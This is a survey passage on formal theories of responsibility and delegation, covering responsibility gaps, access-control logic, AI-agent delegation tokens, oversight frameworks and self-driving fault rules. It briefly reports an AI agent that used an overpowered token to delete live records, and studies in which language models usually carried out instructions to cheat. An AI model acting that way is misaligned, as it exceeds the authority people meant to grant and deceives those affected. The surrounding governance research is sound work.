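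There is no gap if, for every harmful combination of acts, someone had an alternative that would have been safe whatever later people did. This condition has the form "for all, there exists, for all". Problems of this form make up the class Π₃, and Jiang and Naumov proved that confirming the absence of a gap is as hard as any problem in that class. Confirming the absence of diffusion takes only two alternating quantifiers and is as hard as any problem in the corresponding class, Π₂. Both problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems that arise in testing for causes, and probably harder.

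Checking for both problems at once is only as hard as checking for diffusion alone. The proof shows that if every harm must have exactly one responsible party, the first person able to guarantee safety must determine by her choice whether harm occurs. Otherwise someone after her could also have prevented a harm, and two parties would be responsible. So on every path to harm, there was one person who could have guaranteed either safety or harm. A designer who wants this property can build it in by deciding who that person is, which is much easier than testing an arbitrary rule for it.

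### Responsibility for the gap

Where a gap remains, somebody may be responsible for the gap itself. In *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. When the employees take turns under the one-approval rule, the first could have refused, and any later harm would then have been her colleague's responsibility. By approving, she made it possible for records to be lost with nobody responsible, so she is second-order responsible.

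The idea extends to longer chains. Suppose three employees decide in turn and any one approval is enough to cause the harm. If only the third approves, he is responsible in the ordinary sense. If the first refuses and the second approves, the second is responsible for the gap. If the first approves, nobody is responsible for the gap, because nobody could have ensured that it was avoided. The first employee is responsible for that, at the third order. Jiang and Naumov proved that if n people each act once in turn and the harm was avoidable, someone is always responsible at some order up to n. For ten yes-or-no decisions, Shi's earlier and more general theorem guarantees only that someone is responsible by order 1,023, rather than by order 10.

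The main alternative is to hold a group responsible, usually the smallest group that could have prevented the harm. If the first of the three employees refuses and the other two approve, that group is the second and third employees. This doesn't settle which of them is responsible, whereas higher-order responsibility singles out the second.

This is a rather thin kind of responsibility, however. Being responsible for the lack of an accountable party is different from being responsible for the lost records, and in this example who bears it depends on who opened the request first. The idea fits managers better, as in Jiang and Naumov's own example of a conference organiser who never assigns a paper to a reviewer and is therefore responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible. The method also requires that people act in turn. If the two employees decide simultaneously under the one-approval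 rule, every harm is in the gap, so an employee could guarantee avoiding the gap only by guaranteeing that no harm occurs. Neither can do that, and no higher order of responsibility helps.

### Settling for less than a guarantee

All these results require that someone could have prevented the outcome with certainty, which is a very demanding condition. Suppose the modeller includes a one-in-a-million chance that a disk failure will destroy the records whatever anyone decides. Nobody can then guarantee that the records survive, so all three parties stop being responsible under both rules, even when the disk works and their own decisions destroy the records.

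The condition can also pick out the wrong person. Jiang and Naumov describe a driver who braked at a yellow light. The lorry behind was too heavy to stop in time and crashed into him. He could have avoided the collision for certain by driving on, but by then the lorry driver could not have avoided it. Under the condition, only the driver who braked is therefore responsible. A better model might include the lorry driver's earlier choice of how closely to follow, but the definition does not require this.

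Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use the more forgiving account that Beckers later criticised, under which an agent that helped cause the outcome is responsible if it could have made itself less likely to do so. Assume again that someone needs the records. Under the one-approval rule, the first employee is certain to be a cause of the harm if she approves and certain not to be if she refuses. Under the two-approval rule, the probabilities are 90% and 0. She is therefore responsible under both rules, as are her colleague and the agent, so the one-approval rule now leads to diffusion rather than a gap.

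Braham and van Hees's account still allows gaps, which they call voids. For example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and there are two equally likely places. If they go to different ones, neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because either friend's other choice was just as likely to fail.

Some philosophers see a responsibility void in committees that vote on one criterion at a time. Suppose three reviewers each find a different fault in a deletion request. Each fault gets only one vote, so the request passes every check by two votes to one, although all three reviewers would have refused it. Philip Pettit argued that none of them is responsible for the result. Braham and van Hees reply that a reviewer could have stopped the request by voting against her honest opinion on one of the other checks. That is a lot to ask of reviewers whom the company has told to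 assess each check honestly. Adding a final vote on the whole request would be simpler.

Their main theorem concerns a third problem, which they call fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. For example, a hiring committee splits evenly between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for hiring a theorist but not for hiring a man, while the member who voted for Charlie is responsible for hiring a man but not for hiring a theorist.

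Braham and van Hees proved that when there are at least three possible outcomes, only a dictatorship, in which one person can force any outcome from the start, can rule out both voids and fragmentation. Without voids or fragmentation, anyone responsible for one feature of an outcome must be responsible for all of them. If everyone does their utmost for one candidate, that candidate must win, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for the defeat. The whole group can therefore force any outcome. They then take the smallest group that can do so, suppose that its members and the outsiders push for different candidates, and show that the group can contain only one person.

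Braham and van Hees choose to accept fragmentation because they regard dictators as undesirable or impractical and fear that voids would let culpable managers escape responsibility after disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak. Fragmentation also seems right for a company's approval process, where it is often useful to know that one person is responsible for approving a request and another for failing to check it.

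Graded measures weaken the all-or-nothing part of the definition. Under the one-approval rule, each employee has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and a Shapley share of 1/6, so there is no outright gap even if the agent is ineligible. But both values shrink quickly as the group grows. If ten employees could each authorise the deletion and all ten do, each has a degree of 1/10 and a share of 1/110, or about $818 of a $90,000 loss.

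A grade based on people's power to prevent an outcome can also fail to reflect what they did. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021), a survey of formal methods for explaining how systems behave, describes a measure of this kind that gives Suzy and Billy 1/2 each for the broken bottle, although only her rock hit it.

Grades also leave a yes-or-no decision to make, since a company eventually has to decide whom to discipline, and a court whom to hold liable. If the company disciplines only people with a degree of at least 1/2, it will discipline both employees when two approve under the one-approval rule. When three approve, each has a degree of 1/3, so the company disciplines nobody and the gap returns.

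## Handing over authority to act

The models so far assign responsibility for a result while taking the parties' powers as given, such as the agent's power to request a deletion and the employees' power to approve it. But someone had to grant those powers, and at PocketOS this step was arguably the real failure, because a token let the agent do far more than anyone had intended. Logics of permission determine whether a delegate has valid authority, while economic models determine when a principal gains by granting it. Several frameworks published in 2026 are meant to answer both questions for AI agents.

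### Who speaks for whom

In computer security, the standard logic of delegation dates from the early 1990s. Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, wanted a user to be able to ask for the deletion of his files and prove that the command was his. The inputs to their logic are signed statements, assumptions about whom to trust, and an access control list, which names the parties who may give each command. The output is a decision to grant or refuse a request. The logic uses four main expressions:

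- P says s: party P makes the statement s, which can be a command.
- P speaks for Q: anything P says counts as something Q says too.
- P controls s: if P says s, the system accepts s or carries it out.
- P for Q: P acting on Q's behalf, with Q's authorisation.

"Speaks for" hands over everything Q can do. "P for Q" is more cautious, because the combination has only the powers that some access control list gives it. Suppose an employee has appointed an AI agent, which now asks a storage server to delete some records. The server reaches its decision in five steps:

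1. The server receives a message signed with a certain key, which reads "the employee says: delete the records".
2. A certification authority that the server trusts has confirmed that the key belongs to the agent. So the agent says that the employee says to delete the records.
3. The agent also presents a certificate, signed with the employee's key, that names the agent as her delegate. The server trusts her on that subject.
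4. It follows from steps 2 and 3 that "agent for employee" says to delete the records.
5. The server's list gives "agent for employee" control over this command, so the deletion runs.

Without the certificate in step 3, the server would have only the agent's word that it was acting for her.

The agent can pass the job on by issuing, as the employee's delegate, another certificate that names a sub-agent. The same steps then show that "sub-agent for (agent for employee)" says to delete the records. The request carries the whole chain, so a server can refuse anyone but a direct delegate. If the brackets move to give "(sub-agent for agent) for employee", the sub-agent need not have checked that the employee ever appointed the agent, and this is a weaker credential in the logic.

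Both approval rules are easy to write in this notation. The list has a single entry for the two employees signing jointly under the two-approval rule, and a separate entry for each employee under the one-approval rule. But the notation can't represent whether the records are needed (W). A deletion is equally authorised whether or not they are, so the logic can establish who had permission but not whether they used it well.

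The logic does show what was missing at PocketOS. Abadi and colleagues let a server consider both the delegate and the person it acts for, so a file server can refuse a workstation known to be malicious even if a user has logged on to it. Railway's interface checked only the token, so it accepted whoever held it. The logic also lets a party adopt a role that reduces its powers, "as a protection against blunders". An agent in a staging role could not have touched live data unless an access list gave that role access.

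Abadi and colleagues proved that no algorithm can settle every question in the full language of their logic. They had noted in a 1992 version that their axioms never prove anything false but can't prove some true statements. For a restricted language, they give a simple algorithm that compares the chain in the request with each entry on the list, link by link, and they prove that it grants a request exactly when the request follows from the list and the assumptions. What a delegate ought to be able to do still depends on what people put on the lists, and they conclude that the meaning of delegation is "a matter of policy or convention".

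### Identity and limits for AI agents

A companion paper, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, described a working system based on "speaks for". Recent proposals for AI agents follow the same pattern. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two widely used standards that already let people give a calendar application access to their travel bookings, for example. Their design uses three tokens:

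- A user token identifies the person.
- An agent token identifies the AI agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- A delegation token, which the person signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and how a service can check whether the person has withdrawn it.

A service that receives a request can therefore check who is behind it and whether it falls within the limits. Writing those limits is harder. South and colleagues distinguish between limiting an agent's tasks, such as "draft a financial report", and limiting the resources it can access, such as a particular folder or database. They recommend relying mainly on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone has tricked the agent. In their proposed workflow, a user writes in plain English that the agent may edit one project's folders but not the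 financial ones. A language model turns this into formal rules, which the user checks before they take effect.

A system can also ask the user to confirm risky steps as they arise. South and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to "prompt fatigue", where people approve without looking. This would also undermine the approval example, because the logic does not distinguish a careless approval from a careful one.

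*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents created by other agents generally receive only a subset of their parent's permissions. Authority can then only shrink along a chain, but the total is not limited. If an agent that may spend $100 per purchase creates ten sub-agents with the same limit, together they can spend $1,000 at once without any of them exceeding it. *Provable Authority* (2026) therefore adds a limit on the total. Just before each transaction, its protocol reserves the amount from the remaining budget and then issues a single-use credential, so two agents cannot both spend the last $100.

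All these schemes check a request against the permission someone gave. If PocketOS had signed a delegation token with the same excessive powers as its real token, the deletion would have passed every check. But the delegation token would have made it clearer who had authorised the deletion, which matters when logs are used as proof.

### Better information, different goals

Economists start from the principal's decision to delegate. Their models identify the arrangement that is best for the principal, given what the principal and the delegate each know and want. The usual trade-off is that the delegate knows more than the principal but has somewhat different goals.

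Suppose a company receives many small deletion requests, and each deletion saves $10 in storage. As in the approval example, there is a 20% chance that someone needs the records. Half of the needed records are of minor use and cost $50 to lose, while the other half are important and cost $150. The company can't tell these cases apart without checking, but its AI agent can. However, the agent gives weight to storage savings and too little weight to other people's losses.

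| Who decides | Records deleted | Company's average gain per request |
|---|---|---|
| The company, without checking | None | $0 |
| An agent that counts a tenth of any loss | Unneeded and minor | $4 |
| An agent that counts a twentieth of any loss | All | −$10 |
| The company, after a full check | Unneeded only | $8 minus the cost of checking |

If the company decides without checking, it keeps everything, because deleting everything would lose it $10 per request on average. The agent that counts a tenth of any loss treats a $50 loss as $5, so it accepts that loss to save $10, but it refuses to cause a $150 loss. Delegating to that agent is better than keeping everything, and better than checking if a check costs more than $4. The company should not give the second agent unrestricted authority to delete. But if the company could block that agent from deleting important records, the agent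 would also earn it $4. Limiting an agent's permissions can therefore substitute for giving it better goals, provided that somebody knows where the important records are.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) also models the effort it takes to become informed. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision. A manager who has not studied the options will usually accept the recommendation of a subordinate who has, so the subordinate has real but not formal authority. The AI agent in the approval example is in the same position if the employees approve whatever it asks for.

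In their model, the principal learns what the options are worth with probability E and the delegate with probability e. The principal's favourite option is worth B to her, and α is the chance that the delegate's favourite is the same one. If only one of them is informed, that one effectively decides. If both are, the one with formal authority decides, and if neither is, they do nothing. Before the costs of effort, the principal can expect

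E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB if she keeps formal authority

e × αB + (1 − e) × E × B if she gives it away

Most importantly, e depends on who has authority, so the two formulas should not be compared with e held fixed. A subordinate whose manager may overrule him has less reason to study the options. Suppose B is 100, E is 0.5, and e rises from 0.4 to 0.8 when the delegate gets formal authority. The principal then expects 50 + 20α if she keeps it and 10 + 80α if she gives it away. Giving it away is better for her if α is above 2/3.

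*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) applies similar reasoning to a principal who can give the decision to a person or an AI system. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, but the person will study the options only if doing so is likely to affect the outcome. A principal who wants that effort is more likely to let the person decide. She may also invest less in making the AI reliable, or even adopt a biased one. An account of the model by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) described the danger as people who "fall asleep at the wheel".

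This result is a problem for anyone who wants both a reliable agent and attentive reviewers. In the approval example, an employee who checks a request finds a problem 20% of the time. If only 1% of a better agent's requests were to delete records that were still needed, 99 checks in 100 would change nothing. The model's solution is to use a less reliable AI, which makes sense only if the value of the person's knowledge outweighs the harm from the extra mistakes. For deletions, keeping backups would usually be cheaper.

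The economic vocabulary fits AI agents better than some of the economic remedies do. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that economists developed the theory for agents who maximise their own utility under a contract. It recommends spelling out in advance the reasons that a human subordinate would pick up in conversation, and doing so in a form that the agent can follow and the principal can inspect. *Governing AI Agents* argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement are unlikely to work well on systems that make hard-to-interpret decisions at great speed. The numerical example requires only that the delegate behave as if it gave losses too little weight, and a badly chosen training objective could produce that behaviour. Bonuses and threats of dismissal, however, work only if the delegate cares about them.

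### Frameworks written for AI agents

Three proposals from 2026 address delegation to AI agents directly. Google DeepMind's is by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, applies promise theory, an account of how independent agents cooperate. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, proposes a "Minimum Sufficient Oversight Principle", which treats supervision as a scarce resource to allocate. They differ greatly in how much they prove:

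| Framework | Definitions | Theorems | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Delegation, and eleven characteristics of tasks | None | Narrower permissions at each step, checkable tasks, points where liability stops |
| Burgess | Promises, and responsibility as a matter of what each agent accepts | None: an axiom, with arguments in prose | Look for the agent that chose to accept a request or result |
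| Azevedo | Measures of competence, delivered quality and masking | A limit on what a system with random reviews can achieve | Record an agent's work both before and after correction |

Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as a series of decisions that transfers responsibility and accountability as well as authority. If A delegates a task to B, and B gives part of it to C, then B must check C's work and answer to A for it. A checks B's own work and whether B properly checked C's. If C's mistake causes A a loss, A claims from B, and B can then claim from C.

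In long chains of delegation, the original user can't be expected to audit every link, so Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". These are set points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database. Asking a person for new authority is a usable safeguard, but an agent's acceptance of liability means little if it has no assets, which is a problem for the design of penalties. They also warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", a person with no real control whose main function in the chain is to absorb liability. An employee who has to approve hundreds of requests an hour would be an example.

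Burgess instead starts from the axiom that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. From this he derives the Downstream Principle, under which the agent that receives something is responsible for accepting it. If a language model recommends a terrible command, for example, the software that runs the agent is responsible for acting on it and the storage service is responsible for carrying it out, because each could have refused.

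This principle gives a clear reason to hold Railway responsible for accepting the deletion in the PocketOS case. In the approval example, it makes both employees responsible for accepting the agent's request, even under the one-approval rule, where neither is responsible by the strategic test. It is less useful for picking out one responsible party. Burgess gives the AI agent "ultimate responsibility" for shielding the user from harm, the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the user final responsibility for using the service at all. He accepts that the answer will often be a compromise, and that negligence could shift the balance. The principle also conflicts with the DeepMind framework when A accepts bad work from B, because Burgess makes A responsible for accepting it, while Tomašev and colleagues let A claim from B.

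Azevedo's framework is the most mathematical. Its inputs are the success rate σ of the agent's uncorrected work, the fraction c of errors that a reviewer catches, the proportion of work the reviewer can look at, and a target for quality. If the reviewer looks at everything, the success rate after correction is

σ + (1 − σ) × c

Suppose the agent is right two-thirds of the time and the reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The delivered work is then right 90% of the time. Azevedo calls the ratio of the delivered work's accuracy to the agent's own accuracy, here 1.35, the masking index. A manager who sees only the delivered work will think the agent is 35% more accurate than it is, and may give it more authority because of the reviewer's work. This would happen in the approval example if the company judged the agent by how few records were lost rather than by how many of its requests the employees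 refused.

Another formula gives the smallest proportion of work that the reviewer must check:

(target − σ) / ((1 − σ) × c)

If an agent is right 55% of the time and a reviewer catches 65% of the errors in the work they check, the reviewer must check about 85% of the work for 80% of it to be correct. If the required share is above 100%, even checking everything won't reach the target, and the company should not delegate the task in that form.

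The central rule for allocating authority is less convincing. It minimises a total cost of oversight, subject to the quality target, and gives each type of task a weight proportional to

σ × √(σ × (1 − σ))

This weight is highest for tasks that the agent gets right 75% of the time. A task that it gets right 99% of the time receives less than a third as much, and one that it never gets wrong receives nothing. Azevedo explains that reviewing very reliable work rarely finds errors. That is a good reason to review it less, but the weight is meant to represent how much of the work the agent handles under supervision. A company would normally want to hand over the tasks the agent does most reliably first. The odd result comes from the measure of cost, which grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

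The capacity theorem holds when reviews are random, logged, and done at a fixed rate. It adapts a result about sending messages over a noisy line, and its proof assumes the sender can encode messages to survive errors, which most office work does not allow. Azevedo labels the weaker results as approximations and acknowledges that the simulations use the same assumptions as the formulas and that the simulated agents never adapt to their reviewer. The masking index is probably the most useful part, because it requires only two success rates and none of the optimisation.

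### Does responsibility travel with authority?

Most of these frameworks set out how responsibility should be assigned. *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mateescu) lists five conditions for legitimate delegation, such as clear limits and the ability to withdraw authority. Mateescu also holds that delegation in organisations redistributes responsibility rather than removing it. Experiments can show how people redistribute it in practice.

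In *Shifting the Blame*, Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher (2012) put people in groups of four. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to her and the second player and 1 each to the other two. She could also delegate the choice to the second player. One of the other two could then pay to reduce players' earnings.

Most of the punishment fell on the first player when she chose the unfair split herself, but on the second player when she delegated and he chose it. First players also delegated much more often when punishment was possible, which suggests that many of them expected delegating to shift the blame.

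To explain who was punished, Bartling and Fischbacher measured responsibility by how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based only on outcomes or intentions. Suppose the unfair split is 40% likely before anyone moves, and delegates choose it half the time. A first player who chooses it directly raises its probability by 60 percentage points. If she delegates, she raises it by only 10 points, and a delegate who then chooses the unfair split adds the other 50.

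Delegating halves her blame under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness, but reduces it by five-sixths under the measure based on changes in probability. She could have chosen the fair split and reduced the chance of the unfair split to 0, so on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, before accounting for costs, her blameworthiness is 0.5 for delegating and 1 for choosing the unfair split directly.

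Delegating can also make it easier to behave badly. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it and, depending on their group, gave it explicit rules, chose its training data, or set a dial between accuracy and profit.

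About 95% of the participants who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote explicit rules and between 12% and 16% of those who set a goal. The share among those who chose the training data was in between. A rule that turns a 2 into a 6 is plainly an instruction to lie, whereas participants who set a goal could turn a dial towards profit without stating the lie.

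In other studies in the paper, participants wrote instructions for human agents and language models, including GPT-4. Participants did not always ask machines to cheat more than they asked people. But when the instructions called for outright cheating, the models usually complied, while most human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by obeying. Explicit prohibitions on cheating in the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

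The possibility that a human delegate will refuse is therefore a safeguard, and it also lets responsibility shift to the delegate in Bartling and Fischbacher's measure. Suppose the chance of a dishonest result is again 40% before any instruction, and a machine would carry out a dishonest instruction 95% of the time. Giving the instruction then raises the chance of a dishonest result by 55 percentage points, and the machine's compliance adds only 5. By this measure, a more obedient delegate leaves more responsibility with the person who gave the instruction. Bartling and Fischbacher tested the measure on people who delegated to other people, so it is uncertain whether observers would blame the users of an obedient machine in the same way.

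## Fault rules written in advance for self-driving cars

Most of the models described so far assign responsibility after something has happened. A self-driving car adjusts its speed and distance continuously, so its makers need to know beforehand which conduct would put it at fault. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed rules for this in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called the rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They accept that no car can guarantee it will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by highway traffic cannot stop the others from hitting it, so they aim for a car that never causes one.

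The law requires drivers to take reasonable care, but courts decide what that means case by case. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns one interpretation of this duty into formulas. Its designers wanted the formulas to agree with human judgements of fault, to allow driving that does not hold up traffic, and to be simple enough that a company can prove its car obeys them. They thought companies could not rely on test mileage instead. American drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours, so showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the car's planning software.

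### The safe following distance

The central formula gives the gap that a car should leave behind the one in front. It depends on both cars' speeds and on four parameters:

- ρ: the rear car's reaction time
- a: the most it might accelerate during that time
- b_rear: the braking it guarantees after that
- b_front: the hardest braking it has to expect from the front car

In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_front without warning. A car that brakes steadily at rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The rear car first covers v_rear × ρ + ½aρ² while reacting, by which time its speed has risen to v_rear + aρ, and only then starts to brake. The safe distance is the rear car's total travel minus the front car's:

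d = v_rear × ρ + ½aρ² + (v_rear + aρ)² / (2 × b_rear) − v_front² / (2 × b_front)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is 0.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres while reacting and 55.1 while braking, and the front car covers 25 while braking. The safe distance is therefore about 40.4 metres. If the rear car guarantees braking of 6 m/s² instead, the safe distance falls to 22.0 metres.

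### Who is at fault

Under RSS, being closer than the safe distance makes the situation dangerous but is not in itself a fault. Each car must then make a "proper response". The rear car must finish reacting within ρ seconds and then brake at b_rear or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than b_front. A car that breaks these rules before an accident is responsible for it.

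Who is at fault can therefore depend on the parameters. Suppose the two cars have been driving 25 metres apart for some time when the front car brakes at 12 m/s², which Intel's *Parameter Discussion* gives as the limit for modern cars. The rear car reacts in half a second, brakes at its maximum of 6 m/s², and has no room to steer. It needs 43.3 metres to stop and has only 41.7, so it hits the front car. If b_rear is 6, the original gap was safe and the rear car responded properly, so only the front car is responsible. If b_rear is 4, the rear car should already have been dropping back, so both are responsible.

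Sideways movement has its own safe distance, and a situation is dangerous only if the cars are too close in both directions. The cars' duties depend on which distance became unsafe last. When a car cuts in sharply just ahead of another, the gap along the road was already too short and the sideways distance became unsafe last, so the car cutting in must stop moving across. This avoids blaming the car behind for a gap it did not choose.

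Other rules cover rights of way, limited visibility and evasive action. A car must avoid an accident that somebody else is about to cause if it can do so within set limits and without causing another. But failing to do so does not excuse the other party. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' stop-sign example, the driver who ran the sign is therefore responsible under RSS, even though the other driver could have avoided the accident by speeding.

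### What the proof guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if every road user always complies with the rules. Cars start out stationary and at a safe distance from each other. A collision can happen only after the situation becomes dangerous, and at that moment the gap is by definition just large enough for a proper response to prevent a crash. Road users continue the response until the gap is safe again or the danger of collision has passed, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation.

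With many cars on the road, each pair of cars creates its own limit on how a car may accelerate, and a car that obeys the strictest limit satisfies them all. This works only because the front car has no duty to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind. Such a duty could conflict with the duty to brake for a car ahead, even though it might seem reasonable. The definition of fault therefore depended partly on what the designers could prove.

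In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) checked the following-distance rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. They proved that the rule prevents collisions if the cars start at a safe distance, the assumed limits on acceleration and braking hold, and b_rear is smaller than b_front. They also generated monitors from the model that can detect when a car's behaviour no longer matches it and the proof no longer applies.

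The condition on braking matters because the formula can fail when the rear car has better brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that two cars can collide while braking even though the formula puts the rear car's stopping point behind the front car's. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4, with the other values as before. The formula gives a safe distance of 0, but the rear car gains about 1.9 metres before its better brakes take effect. The paper adds a term for such cases. Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, funded the work and employed Weast.

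The theorem also implies that whenever two cars in plain view of each other collide, at least one of them broke a rule, so responsibility can be diffused but there is no gap. A gap can reappear when objects are hidden. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leader swerves at the last moment around a stationary car that the follower could not see, and the follower hits the stationary car. The follower is not responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance from whatever was ahead. The leader broke that rule but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether it can be blamed. Counterfactual dependence gives a clearer answer here, because if the leader had braked in time, the follower would have braked too.

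Unusual events cause a different problem. Koopman and colleagues mention a boulder that falls onto the road and stops the front car faster than any brakes could. Read literally, the rules make the front car responsible, because it slowed down faster than b_front. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, excludes such events from the scenario in advance, with a comet as its example. This is sensible, but someone has to decide which other events to exclude.

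### Errors in what the car perceives

The proof covers a car's decisions and assumes its measurements are correct. In the worked example, a car that overestimates the front car's speed by 1 metre per second leaves about 2.6 metres too little space. If it then brakes too late, it is responsible under RSS, which assigns responsibility based on what a car did and makes exceptions only for what was hidden from view. A degree of blame would instead depend on what the car had reason to believe.

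Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing separately and propose redundant systems. If two systems fail independently and each makes a dangerous error about once in 30,000 hours, both will do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. A company could then test its sensors on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. This depends heavily on the systems failing independently, and thick fog, for example, could affect cameras and laser sensors together. Koopman and colleagues also point out that a run of bad readings is always possible, so no proof can cover the whole car.

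### Choosing the parameters

Even with perfect sensors, a self-driving car cannot know how hard the car in front can brake. Assuming that it can brake very hard protects against more surprises but makes the self-driving car leave very large gaps. At the extreme, it would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) states that parameters like this one set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

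Published values differ considerably. Intel's values are a cautious starting point for its open software library. The German values come from *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which used the RSS distance to find dangerous moments in drone recordings of highway traffic.

| Parameters | Reaction time | Acceleration | Rear braking | Front braking | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
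|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| With better rear braking | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Intel's starting values | 1 s | 3.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 65.8 m |
| German highway study | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 32.0 m |

The German study uses a rear braking value chosen to match a local rule of thumb, under which a safe gap in metres is half the speed in kilometres per hour. At 100 km/h, the rule gives 50 metres, the study's parameters give about 48 and Intel's give about 104. Intel warns that a large difference between the two braking values makes it impossible for a car to drive in dense traffic.

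Road conditions have an even larger effect. For two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances from 1.4 metres to 727 metres. The longest is for a car on ice following one on a good surface. They propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow categories, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving safety within each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has correctly identified its category. This makes the proofs more useful, but their guarantees can still fail if the car doesn't detect a patch of ice.

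The same kind of threshold determines whether a car or a pedestrian is at fault. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a pedestrian running along a residential road at 10 km/h is responsible if a car enters her path more than 15 metres ahead and she runs into it. The 15 metres appears to be an error, since the paper's formula and parameters give about 5 metres.

### A company defining its own fault

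Mobileye has an interest in how these rules assign fault, because it sells self-driving systems to carmakers and, as Popa (2026) reported in *Mobileye to launch its own US robotaxi service in 2027*, intends to operate its own cars. A manufacturer that writes the rules could choose ones that its cars will rarely break.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that regulators should set the parameters, and they published the rules in a form any manufacturer can use. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* adds that blame would otherwise remain subjective, and offers RSS as a starting point for discussion. Publishing the rules makes self-serving choices easier to detect, and a court deciding whether someone was negligent would not have to accept the rules.

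A regulator should be especially reluctant to let a company choose the values it assumes for other drivers. A company that raises b_rear may leave shorter gaps, but its own cars must then brake harder when the situation becomes dangerous. Lowering b_front also shortens the gap, but it puts the burden on other people. In the worked example, reducing b_front from 8 to 6 m/s² cuts the safe distance from 40.4 to 32.0 metres, and a driver ahead who brakes at 7 m/s² in a dangerous situation is now at fault.

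### Tests on traffic and in simulation

Independent tests suggest that the rules can prevent crashes but that the results depend on the parameters. *On the Development of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Distance by an RSS Model* describes a study by Xu and colleagues, who adjusted RSS using dangerous car-following events recorded in Shanghai. The adjusted version was safer than both the original and the human drivers. Because the improvement came from recalibration, it supports the form of the rules more than any standard set of values. The same review reports that Liu and colleagues tested RSS in situations where another car cut in with less than three seconds to a collision, and concluded that it could help keep various driving algorithms safe.

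Researchers also use RSS to assess other systems. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues translated the rules into a formal language so that software can check recorded driving against them (*Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*). *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) searches for accidents in simulation and uses RSS to classify the car's response at each moment, which helps developers concentrate on the accidents their car could have prevented.

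A more recent method replaces the car under test with a reference driver and reruns the encounter. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) keeps the other car's path fixed and changes only how the tested car responds, much like an intervention in a causal model. Its main reference is a "fuzzy" driver model that brakes gradually as the danger grows, which is closer to how people drive than a model that switches between safe and unsafe. It also uses RSS to check whether the verdict depends on the reference chosen.

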